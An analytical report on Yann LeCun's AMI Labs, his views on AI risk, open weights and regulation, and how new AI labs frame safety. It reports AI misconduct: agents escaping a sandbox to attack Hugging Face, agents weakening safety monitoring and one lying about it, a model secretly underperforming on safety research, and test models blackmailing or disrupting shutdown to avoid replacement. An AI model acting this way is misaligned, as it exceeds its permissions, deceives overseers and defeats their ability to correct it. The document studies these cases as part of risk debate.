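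Other researchers have replied that technologies that could be enormously profitable rarely arrive all at once, because weaker versions usually come first and make money. Several rivals to the standard LLM design match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that computing power and data matter more than a clever algorithm. Some researchers also doubt that the brain's method is so simple. JEPA's record so far supports the gradual view, since each version has been somewhat better than the last and still fails at most long tasks. LLMs' record is mixed, as the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from less than 1 percent to above 60 percent within months.

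LeCun told Manyika it was "complete BS" that ten people working in secret could solve the problem. This doesn't fully answer Byrnes, who expects the ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, much as LeCun recommends. A small group would then need to add only the last step. Byrnes may well be wrong about how little would be missing, but publishing the earlier research does not guarantee that the public would have warning of that step.

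### The agent incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

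OpenAI had been running the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software from outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, which that company has since fixed, and that OpenAI had not intended to release any of the models involved. In late August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had coordinated. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

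LeCun told Forlini on October 1 that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs don't understand the basics of cybersecurity.

LeCun is right about much of this. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents hated anyone or wanted power, and a company that learns so late what its own software is doing has seriously failed to supervise it. But developers cannot patch a flaw nobody knows about, so the agents might also have escaped a better sandbox. And they did what OpenAI asked only in the sense that they were pursuing a task it had set. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to break into Hugging Face. In 2019, Russell described this kind of system, which pursues an assigned goal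 by means its owners would have forbidden.

The incidents OpenAI reported later are harder to blame on leaky sandboxes. On October 20 it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence at a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

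On November 4, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause.

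In this case the model was not doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, but it did not break out of anything, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. Better training might have prevented it, as LeCun could argue, but engineers can't reliably prevent something whose cause they haven't found. He could also argue that all of these systems are LLMs and that AMI's will work differently. That would be a reason to prefer AMI's design, but it would not remove concerns about the systems companies are running now.

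LeCun treats "preventable" as though it meant "not dangerous". Most industrial disasters were preventable, and investigators usually find a valve that someone should have replaced or a warning that someone ignored. Knowing how to avoid a danger reduces it only to the extent that people act on that knowledge. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint as LeCun that week about the labs' grasp of security, but drew the opposite conclusion, giving it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world".

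In 2019, LeCun argued that only "unbelievably stupid" people would give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards. He now says that some of the leading developers can't build a decent sandbox. If he is right about them, that weakens his earlier argument, which depends on developers being sensible.

A better defense of his position is that people learn from accidents. Hugging Face caught the attack, the other company fixed its flaw, and OpenAI published what it had found. In Seoul, LeCun extended his comparison with aviation, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But learning from accidents works only if people notice the accident and survive it. In the 2019 debate, Bengio warned that more powerful systems are better at exploiting faulty objectives, and that each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react. The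 incidents of 2026 caused limited damage, so they fit both the hopeful view and Bengio's.

LeCun has also given two different accounts of how well developers can control LLMs. In Zurich in June, he cited the limits of fine-tuning as a reason to choose AMI's approach. Later, in Seoul, he offered the reassurance that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. Both statements are true if fine-tuning makes bad behavior rare but doesn't eliminate it. In that case, having no concerns means trusting that the rare failures will stay small, and LeCun's main reason for thinking they will is that today's AI isn't smart enough to do much harm.

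### The harm that warnings do

LeCun thinks the warnings are dangerous. He told Forlini that it is "incredibly destructive for everybody" when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say AI could kill everyone, and that this frightens the public. In May 2026 he had complained about predictions that AI would wipe out jobs, saying that young people take them seriously and that this has "a profound effect on their psychology" (Fortune, 2026). He urged high school students to go to college anyway and not to abandon a field they enjoy for fear that it will have no entry-level jobs.

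Other critics say this too. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that science-fiction scenarios are harmless as an occasional topic but "very, very harmful" to young people and to technology once they dominate public debate. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse.

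LeCun offers little evidence for the size of the harm. He presents no survey of teenagers and doesn't compare students who heard the warnings with students who didn't. The best evidence in Forlini's article is a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. This shows that the fear is making some people ill, but they are AI specialists, not teenagers.

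LeCun takes their distress as a sign of poor judgment. He blames effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good and that has funded much work on AI risk. He calls EA "super toxic" and says its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". But people can be distressed by a real danger as well as by an imaginary one, so their distress doesn't show whether the risk is real. That has to be judged from evidence about the risk itself. The harm done by warnings is still a good reason to word them carefully and to avoid false precision about dates.

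LeCun's explanation of why executives give these warnings is also hard to follow. Capacity reported that he told Axios not to listen to chief executives, because they gain from making their products look powerful. But he told Forlini that saying AI can kill us all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims can be true, since an executive might hope to impress investors and end up scaring the public. But if the warnings are terrible for business, that is some evidence that the people giving them are sincere. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since AMI competes for money with the companies he criticizes.

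### What AMI's success would change

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, have reached the opposite conclusion. Bengio said in September 2026 that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that it needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He considers autonomous agents the central threat because of their cyberattacks and their ability to manipulate people. Hinton said in Toronto in November that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

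At the same event Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for really helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Models can do this without a survival instinct, so the argument about elephants and testosterone doesn't address his worry. The fixed intrinsic cost in LeCun's design addresses part of it, but a planner can exploit a badly written cost just as a model can exploit a bad grading system.

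It is more useful to ask which of LeCun's reasons would still hold if his company achieved its goals than to count famous names. All four know the technology well, so their reputations won't settle the disagreement.

LeCun's claim that the necessary methods are still missing would no longer hold if AMI succeeded. AMI exists to find those methods, so the better it does, the less time is left. The same goes for his remark in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said there that robots need a completely new kind of AI that predicts what will happen next, so that they can do things nobody trained them to do. If AMI builds it, he could no longer cite the limits of current AI as a reason to feel safe.

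One of his replies to Russell would also fail. LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. In his account, developers trained each system in advance to optimize an objective, and the system then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it could not depart from its original behavior. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. AMI wants to build roughly that kind of machine, and Russell's argument applies most directly to such machines.

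If AMI succeeded, some of LeCun's other claims would still hold. A world model would still have no evolved wish to rule, and frightening teenagers would still be harmful. His claim that people can keep such machines under control could even become stronger, if AMI showed that its guardrails held as its systems became more capable and searched harder for ways to reach their goals. Most of his case against extinction risk would depend on that result, because he could no longer argue that the necessary methods are missing.

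## What AMI has published, withheld and asked of regulators

LeCun wants open models and no special restrictions on developing them. He does not share the fear of catastrophe that would give a lab reasons to withhold its strongest models and ask governments to limit the whole industry. AMI's conduct is weaker evidence of his policy views than his speeches are, because the company has had little to release and nothing to sell.

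### Papers and code, but no trained model

AMI Labs says it wants to build the future of AI with industry partners and product developers, and with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". "Open source" can mean the code alone or the code and the model's weights. Code lets other people run the method described in a paper on their own data. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them has the finished model without paying to train it.

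For most of AMI's first year, its researchers' papers still showed ties to earlier employers such as Meta, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). That changed on October 5 with H-JEPA, a system that plans at several time scales. All five authors identified themselves as AMI researchers and released their code. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is LeCun's doctoral student at New York University and became an AMI intern in May. On the same day, Artem Zholus announced RoboJEPA, a model for several kinds of robot with up to 8 billion parameters. Michael Rabbat and Randall Balestriero helped write EB-JEPA, an open-source library for building JEPA models, which is listed on Mila's *Yann Lecun* page.

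AMI had released no model weights when FutureSearch checked in August, and the October releases that French Tech Journal described were papers and code. The best-known JEPA weights available to outsiders are those of Meta's V-JEPA 2.

This is a respectable record for a year-old company, and it lets other researchers test AMI's claims. But AMI gives up little by publishing at this stage, and doing so helps it hire researchers, many of whom want to publish. The decision to publish will be harder when a customer is paying for a model that its competitors would like to download for free.

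Meta has already faced that decision. French Tech Journal reported that LeCun, speaking at VivaTech, described weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to release Llama 2. He and Andrew Bosworth argued strongly for release, Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed, and many startups built on the model. Meta has since become much more closed, and Chinese labs now lead in open models. AMI could also become more closed.

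### The dispute over open weights

In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the US Congress that once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use it or take it back (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user or correct a flaw for everybody at once. If users download the weights, they can train away the model's refusals, and old copies keep their flaws. Someone who downloaded one of AMI's world models could run it without the guardrails.

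If ten million people download a model and one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder, that is ten people. The danger depends on how much the model helps them and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Someone who thinks a single successful attack could kill millions will object to the release even if the model helps only slightly.

In a keynote at UN Open Source Week, LeCun said the dangers of misuse are "very widely overstated" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He worries more that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every model is biased, he argued, so cultural diversity and democracy will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants. He said people need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. According to Digital Watch, he also argues that open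 development is faster and that transparency makes it safer.

To widen the choice, LeCun is promoting Project Tapestry through the AI Alliance, a nonprofit. The project's partners would train a shared LLM on their own data and exchange only the model's parameters, so the model would learn from all of them without any partner sharing its data. Each country or company could then fine-tune the model for its own purposes. The project held its first workshop in Paris in early May, with participants from several European countries, India, Japan, Vietnam and elsewhere.

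LeCun's best reason for open LLMs is the danger of concentrated control over information. That danger is real, and people who fear extinction can worry about it too. But his argument concerns assistants built on LLMs, which AMI does not make. A model that runs a chemical plant has no influence on what anyone reads, so the argument gives AMI no particular reason to release its own weights.

LeCun's favorite comparison is between limits on access to AI and attempts to stop the printing press. He calls such limits "medieval obscurantism". At VivaTech he described LLMs as a means of spreading knowledge rather than generating it. The comparison fits a chatbot answering questions about history, but it fits an AI agent less well, because an agent can carry out tasks that a book can only describe. It fits AMI's planned products worst of all, because their whole purpose is to act.

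His position seems to be more than a way of attacking a rival. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. LeCun condemned the order, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026): "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Maddyness reported that he also criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos, which can find security flaws in software, to selected companies. He granted that AI tools involve risks "and those risks must be mitigated", but called restricted access a form of control.

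### Rules for frontier models

LeCun's view of regulation has changed little since 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. The state could have sued developers who failed to do so. LeCun, then at Meta, argued that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He said developers liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing open models.

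He had a point, because a developer cannot supervise strangers who have downloaded its model. The legislature partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, an objection close to LeCun's own view.

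In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing a three-part plan for regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. LeCun rejected a pause in a lecture at the Paris university Sciences Po, and AgoraVox carried a recording of it that month (*Yann Le Cun*, 2026). According to French Tech Journal, he warned in the lecture that fears about safety could entrench the industry's dominant companies. In Seoul in October he again argued against slowing down.

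By November the dispute had become personal. LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" ever since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". According to Faisal, Anthropic says it never sought a ban. But a law could effectively ban open models without mentioning them. If it required developers to be able to withdraw every copy of a model, for example, they could not legally publish the weights. Whether a proposal threatens open models therefore depends on what it requires, whatever Amodei's motives are.

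The worry about entrenchment is reasonable, because safety testing has fixed costs. A $10 million program would take 1 percent of AMI's first funding round but might exceed a small startup's entire budget. Legislators can exempt small developers, as SB 1047's cost threshold would have done. Karpf shares some of LeCun's suspicion, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. But he concludes that the industry should not be trusted to police itself, and thinks the present race among lightly regulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. So distrust of Anthropic can just as well lead someone to support stricter public regulation.

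LeCun accepts some rules, as his comparison with aviation shows. But aviation rules cover components as well as the final application, so a jet engine needs its own certificate whichever airplane it goes into. Under similar rules, a regulator could inspect a general-purpose world model before anyone built it into a robot.

### Rules for hospitals, factories and homes

Governments already regulate the markets AMI has chosen. These product rules depend mainly on what a system is for, so the same world model could face strict requirements in one device and light ones in another. In the European Union, the main rules for some likely products are these:

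| Product | Main EU rules |
|---|---|
| Software that recommends a drug dose | Medical-device law, usually with an outside inspection; the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| A safety controller in the electricity supply | The AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027, besides the industry's own rules |
| A factory robot | Machinery law, with a new regulation from January 2027 |
| Smart glasses that describe a room | General product-safety law; medical-device law if the maker sells them for diagnosis or treatment |

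The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *La Machine #90* that Brussels has begun enforcing it. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to the dates above. Makers of high-risk systems will have to identify foreseeable dangers, document their training data and design, keep logs, and let a person oversee and stop the system. They will also have to show that the system is accurate and resists errors and attacks. For a planner like AMI's, those errors should include misleading action sequences that its search can find by accident.

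Industrial customers often ask for a numerical failure rate as well. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a continuously running system at the second of four safety levels must fail dangerously less than once per million hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. They could reach that in about four months by running a thousand copies at once, but they might have to restart the test if they retrained the model.

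Plants usually avoid the problem by keeping a simple, separate safety system that shuts the process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. AMI's model could then search for efficient settings without being the final safeguard. This is a good way to make a fallible controller acceptable, because the shutdown system is simple and the controller cannot disable it. People worried about superintelligence doubt they could arrange the same for a superintelligent system.

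Rules meant to prevent catastrophes are based on a model's general capabilities, often estimated roughly from the computing power used to train it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents, whatever product the model is used in. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so a model of RoboJEPA's size would need to process about 200 trillion pieces to reach the threshold. A world model that produces only representations might not even count as general-purpose, because the European Commission's guidelines define that category mainly by the ability to generate language, images or video. If LeCun is right that his approach needs far less computing power than LLMs, a very capable AMI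 model could fall outside the rules meant for the most capable models.

Product rules also have a gap, since they mostly apply when a company sells or deploys something. OpenAI had not intended to release any of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a check before sale would have come too late. If regulators covered only applications, as LeCun prefers, preventing this kind of accident would depend on the lab's own precautions.

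AMI's website has links for contact, hiring, press and updates, but no evident link to a safety policy. Several of its larger rivals publish the tests they run before releasing a model and the results that would make them hold it back. Without a comparable document from AMI, outsiders cannot tell what it would do if one of its models behaved dangerously during research. The company may well have internal rules, and a lab without a product has less to explain to customers.

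### Nabla as the first test

AMI's partnership with Nabla comes closest to testing its safety claim. LeCun advised Nabla before AMI existed. Nabla's board let LeBrun leave to run AMI in exchange for privileged access to AMI's world models, according to *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. Brian Manning has since become Nabla's chief executive. AMI has also announced a partnership on physical and industrial AI with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, French Tech Journal reports, but Nabla's plans are more specific.

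LeBrun has a practical reason to want an alternative to LLMs. At Nabla he saw the risks of using models that invent facts in medicine, The Sociable notes. The partners plan to simulate the complexity of running busy healthcare settings and reduce the mental load on staff, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*.

A planner like AMI's optimizes only for its objectives, so using one well in a hospital depends mostly on choosing the right ones. If its only objective were to shorten waiting times, it could do so by sending patients home too early. Nabla would have to add a limit on readmissions or complications, and the world model would have to predict them well enough for the limit to work.

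The first uses may not need a regulator's approval. American law does not treat software for scheduling and other administration as a medical device. It also exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can check the reasons for its advice. A world model works with lists of numbers that a doctor could not check, so a system that used one to recommend treatment would probably count as a device. Nabla would then have to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that the system was safe and effective for that use. A scheduling tool, however, could be on the market for years without anyone outside the two companies examining AMI's guardrails.

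## What other new labs said about safety when they were founded

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all linked their work to danger, though some did so more plainly than others at the start. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first company whose main mission was to build AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. In 2011, Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December, he and OpenAI's other founders wrote in their launch post that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Anthropic's founders introduced it in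 2021 as an AI safety and research company, but their announcement was about systems that were unpredictable, unreliable and hard to understand. They did not explain their fear of catastrophe at length until 2023, so a launch announcement can understate what founders believe.

Mistral, another Paris company, departed from this pattern before AMI did. Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. They presented it as a European developer of open models. A year later, Mensch told the New York Times that the talk about AGI was "about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI. AMI is therefore not the first well-funded lab whose leader rejects the usual fears, but the two leaders have different reasons. Mensch doubts that AGI is coming at all, and if he is right, Mistral's success will not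 create a superintelligence to worry about. LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain but denies that this is dangerous, and AMI's success would test that view.

### How the founding texts use the word "safety"

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within five days. Seven of the labs that have started since then make a useful comparison with AMI. All have prominent founders, ambitious technical aims and a public account of their purpose from around the time they started or, in one case, relaunched. The list is incomplete, and two labs are on it because safety is their subject, so the proportion of labs giving each answer is not meaningful. New labs also keep appearing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, reports that the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have raised $110 million for Noeri,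 which aims at a world with thousands of leading models instead of a few.

Founders describe safety as the reason their lab exists, a duty it accepts while pursuing another goal, or a property of its product. Some don't use the word at all. To tell these cases apart, one can delete every sentence about safety and see how much of the argument for the lab is left.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Hetzner (2024) notes that Sutskever had helped lead the failed attempt to remove Altman. SSI describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and calls building it the most important technical problem of our time. It promises to protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

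SSI's founders never say in their founding statement what an unsafe superintelligence would do, and they don't mention extinction, loss of control or misuse. They imply that it would be dangerous by calling safe superintelligence the most important problem of our time. Sutskever was more explicit with the journalist Ashlee Vance, telling him that he meant safety in the sense of nuclear safety, not the "trust and safety" work internet companies do to police what their users post.

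SSI also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while its safety "always remains ahead". This limits the company's speed only if it would slow down when its safety work fell behind. To know when to slow down, it would need a way to compare progress in safety with progress in capabilities, and the founders did not propose one. SSI was still clearly founded for the sake of safety, but a lab can have that purpose without committing to caution about speed.

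LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, belongs in the same category and is more specific about the danger. Bengio promised it would put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". His reasons and proposed system are close enough to LeCun's technical argument to need a fuller comparison below.

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in February 2025, aims to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It makes three safety commitments further down in its statement of aims, under a heading about learning from products. It promises to prevent misuse of its released models while giving users as much freedom as possible, tell the industry what it learns about building safe systems, and help outside researchers by sharing code, data and the specifications that describe how its models should behave.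 On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company planned shared safety work and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The main argument for the lab does not depend on these commitments. The lab does not fit the classification perfectly, however, because Murati's team begins by complaining that scientific understanding of advanced AI "lags behind rapidly advancing capabilities". Closing that gap is one of the lab's reasons for existing, and people who fear advanced AI want to close it too. But the team presents the gap mainly as an obstacle to public discussion and to using AI well, and does not suggest that it could lead to disaster.

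Thinking Machines and SSI also disagree about how a lab learns to make AI safe. Murati's team expects to learn a great deal from its products, because methods such as monitoring a model after release should still be useful for more capable systems. Sutskever and his co-founders promise "no distraction" from product cycles. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a company can learn from it, correct the chatbot and try again, but this method is much less attractive if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

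Reflection AI is the hardest to classify. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in 2024 to build superintelligent autonomous systems, and it launched in March 2025 with $130 million. SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that it raised $2 billion that October and relaunched as a developer of open models. According to eeNews Europe, the team said the answer to AI safety was "rigorous science conducted in the open" instead of secrecy. It promised to invest in evaluations, security research and standards for releasing models responsibly.

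Most of this is a duty that comes with releasing powerful models. But the founders also use safety as one argument for building open models. If outside researchers can examine a model, they can find dangers that its developer missed, so an open lab might make AI safer than a closed one would. LeCun makes a similar argument for openness. The founders' case for urgency does not depend on safety, however. They said that the opportunity to build leading open models was closing and might be the last, and they did not claim that the world needed Reflection because AI was dangerous.

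Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company did not mention safety in its founding statement of September 2024. Jordan Jacobs, whose firm invested in World Labs, reproduced the statement in a blog post (*Introducing World Labs*). World Labs wanted to give AI "spatial intelligence", the ability to understand and reason about three-dimensional scenes. It planned to begin with virtual worlds for artists, designers, developers and engineers.

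The founders called AI "part of the continuous progress of technology" and explicitly declined to treat it as unique. This position leaves little room for a safety rationale, because people who found labs over the danger from AI usually think it differs from earlier tools in some important way, such as that it could pursue its own goals. The only "control" the founders promised in their statement was a user's control over a virtual scene.

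World Labs is the closest of the seven to AMI in technology, since both build world models. Its later *About Us* page added robotics and spoke of AI "operating reliably in both virtual and physical worlds", which is nearer to AMI's language but still doesn't mention safety. So the technology alone doesn't lead founders to promise safety. In September 2026, World Labs announced in *Research & Insights* that it was joining the chipmaker AMD.

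Periodic Labs also said nothing about safety when it launched in the fall of 2025. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher from Google DeepMind. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted most of the founders' argument in *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). They want to build an AI scientist and the automated laboratories where it will run experiments. They reason that intelligence is not enough for science, because ideas have to be tested against reality. Experiments also produce data that exists nowhere else, including the failures that researchers seldom publish. One goal is to find materials that superconduct, or carry electricity without loss, at higher temperatures.

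The omission is a little surprising, because an automated laboratory has the ordinary dangers of any laboratory, and the founders emphasize that it gives their AI "the tools to act". A promise of product safety like AMI's would have fit easily in the statement. The blog abridged the statement, so the classification is slightly uncertain, but the founders' case for the company does not depend on safety.

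Ineffable Intelligence has the most ambitious aim of the group. Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, that Silver had left to start the company. He led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In April, a month after AMI raised $1.03 billion, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion, which Fortune calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, which co-led the round, describe Ineffable's mission in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as making "first contact with superintelligence."

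Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that learns entirely by trial and error, without first studying human writing, as LLMs do, or imitating people. It would act in an environment, observe the consequences and improve, and might eventually work out the laws of physics for itself. AlphaGo Zero, one of Silver's earlier programs, learned Go this way by playing against itself, and became stronger than versions that had studied human games. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI investment fund, similarly says it is backing systems that can go beyond the limits of human knowledge.

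Neither investor mentions safety, but both were explaining why they had invested and may have left out cautions that Silver would include. Huang and Lin call the "Era of Experience" the company's guiding idea. The 2025 essay of that name, which Silver wrote with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, does discuss the risks. Silver and Sutton warned that people would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues long-term goals by itself, and that a system that learns without human data may be harder to understand. They also saw some safety benefits. For example, an agent could notice that its behavior was upsetting people and change it.

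Together with AMI, which claims safety as a property of its product, the seven labs compare as follows:

| Lab | Launch | Decisive words | Role of safety | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Reason | The founders name no danger |
| World Labs | September 2024 | "part of the continuous progress of technology" | Absent | None |
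| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | "maintaining a high safety bar" | Duty | Better understanding of AI is also one of its aims |
| LawZero | June 2025 | "prioritizing safety over commercial imperatives" | Reason | None |
| Periodic Labs | Fall 2025 | "Our goal is to create an AI scientist" | Absent | The reprinted text is abridged |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 (relaunch) | "rigorous science conducted in the open" | Duty | Safety is also an argument for open models |
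| AMI Labs | January 2026 | "controllable and safe" | Property | The company does not define "controllable" |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | "first contact with superintelligence" | Absent | The words are an investor's |

AMI is the only one of the eight labs that presents safety mainly as a feature of the products it hopes to sell. It also promises more about its systems than World Labs, Periodic or Ineffable did. Someone who read only the mission statements could easily think AMI was more worried about AI's dangers than those three, although its chairman is one of the best-known critics of such worries.

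### Bengio's LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio announced LawZero in Montreal on June 3, 2025. It started with more than 15 researchers and about $30 million in donations, roughly 3 percent of what AMI raised nine months later. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization associated with Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Schmidt also invested in AMI. The Decoder reported that Bengio planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, to focus on LawZero.

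Bengio and his team founded LawZero in 2025 in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing "deception, self-preservation, and goal misalignment", the last of which means pursuing goals people did not intend. Bengio says he changed direction in 2023, when he recognized how quickly private labs were approaching AGI. He made LawZero a nonprofit to protect it from market and government pressure to compromise on safety.

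Bengio's examples included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, according to The Decoder. In a test that Anthropic designed, Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and learned that an engineer planned to replace it. It often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. The nonprofit Palisade Research found that o3 sometimes interfered with a script meant to shut it down. Both tests were artificial, and Anthropic had deliberately left its model few other ways to avoid replacement. The results are good evidence that models can behave this way, but they don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

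LawZero's list of dangers ranges from algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse to loss of human control. Like SSI's founders, Bengio did not use the word "extinction" in his launch text. But according to Fortune (2026), he has warned for several years that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence, particularly because they might try to preserve themselves and deceive people. This danger is the main reason for LawZero, whereas LeCun considers it imaginary and has other reasons for AMI.

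Bengio wants to build a system called Scientist AI. Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, reported that Bengio's aim was "honest" AI. Bengio has compared today's agents to actors who imitate people and try to please them, and his own system to a psychologist who can understand bad behavior without taking part in it. Scientist AI would learn mainly to explain the world and answer questions about it. It would not pursue goals in the world, and it would show its reasoning so people could examine it.

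Bengio and colleagues described the design in a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part is a world model that generates theories to explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving more weight to theories that the data support better. The answers are probabilities, so they can reflect uncertainty when plausible theories disagree.

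Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent, a use that Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) presents as the team's initial aim. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm:

P(harm | action) = sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(harm | action, theory)

If the chance is above a chosen limit, the system blocks the action. Suppose a hospital's AI agent wants to delete a folder of old files. The data give a 90 percent probability to the theory that the files are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1 percent chance of hurting a patient. They give a 10 percent probability to the theory that some are the only copies of medical records, in which case the chance is 50 percent. The overall chance of harm is:

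(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0509, or about 5 percent

With a limit of 1 percent, Scientist AI blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the chance at 0.1 percent and let the agent continue. In earlier work, Bengio and colleagues also considered a more cautious rule based on a pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. That rule would protect people better if the system had misjudged the probabilities, but it would also block more harmless actions.

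This resembles LeCun's argument. Both men think that current LLM training produces systems that developers cannot make safe enough by correcting them afterward, and both promise safety by design. Both also base their alternative on a world model, and want a machine to predict the consequences of an action before a person or machine takes it.

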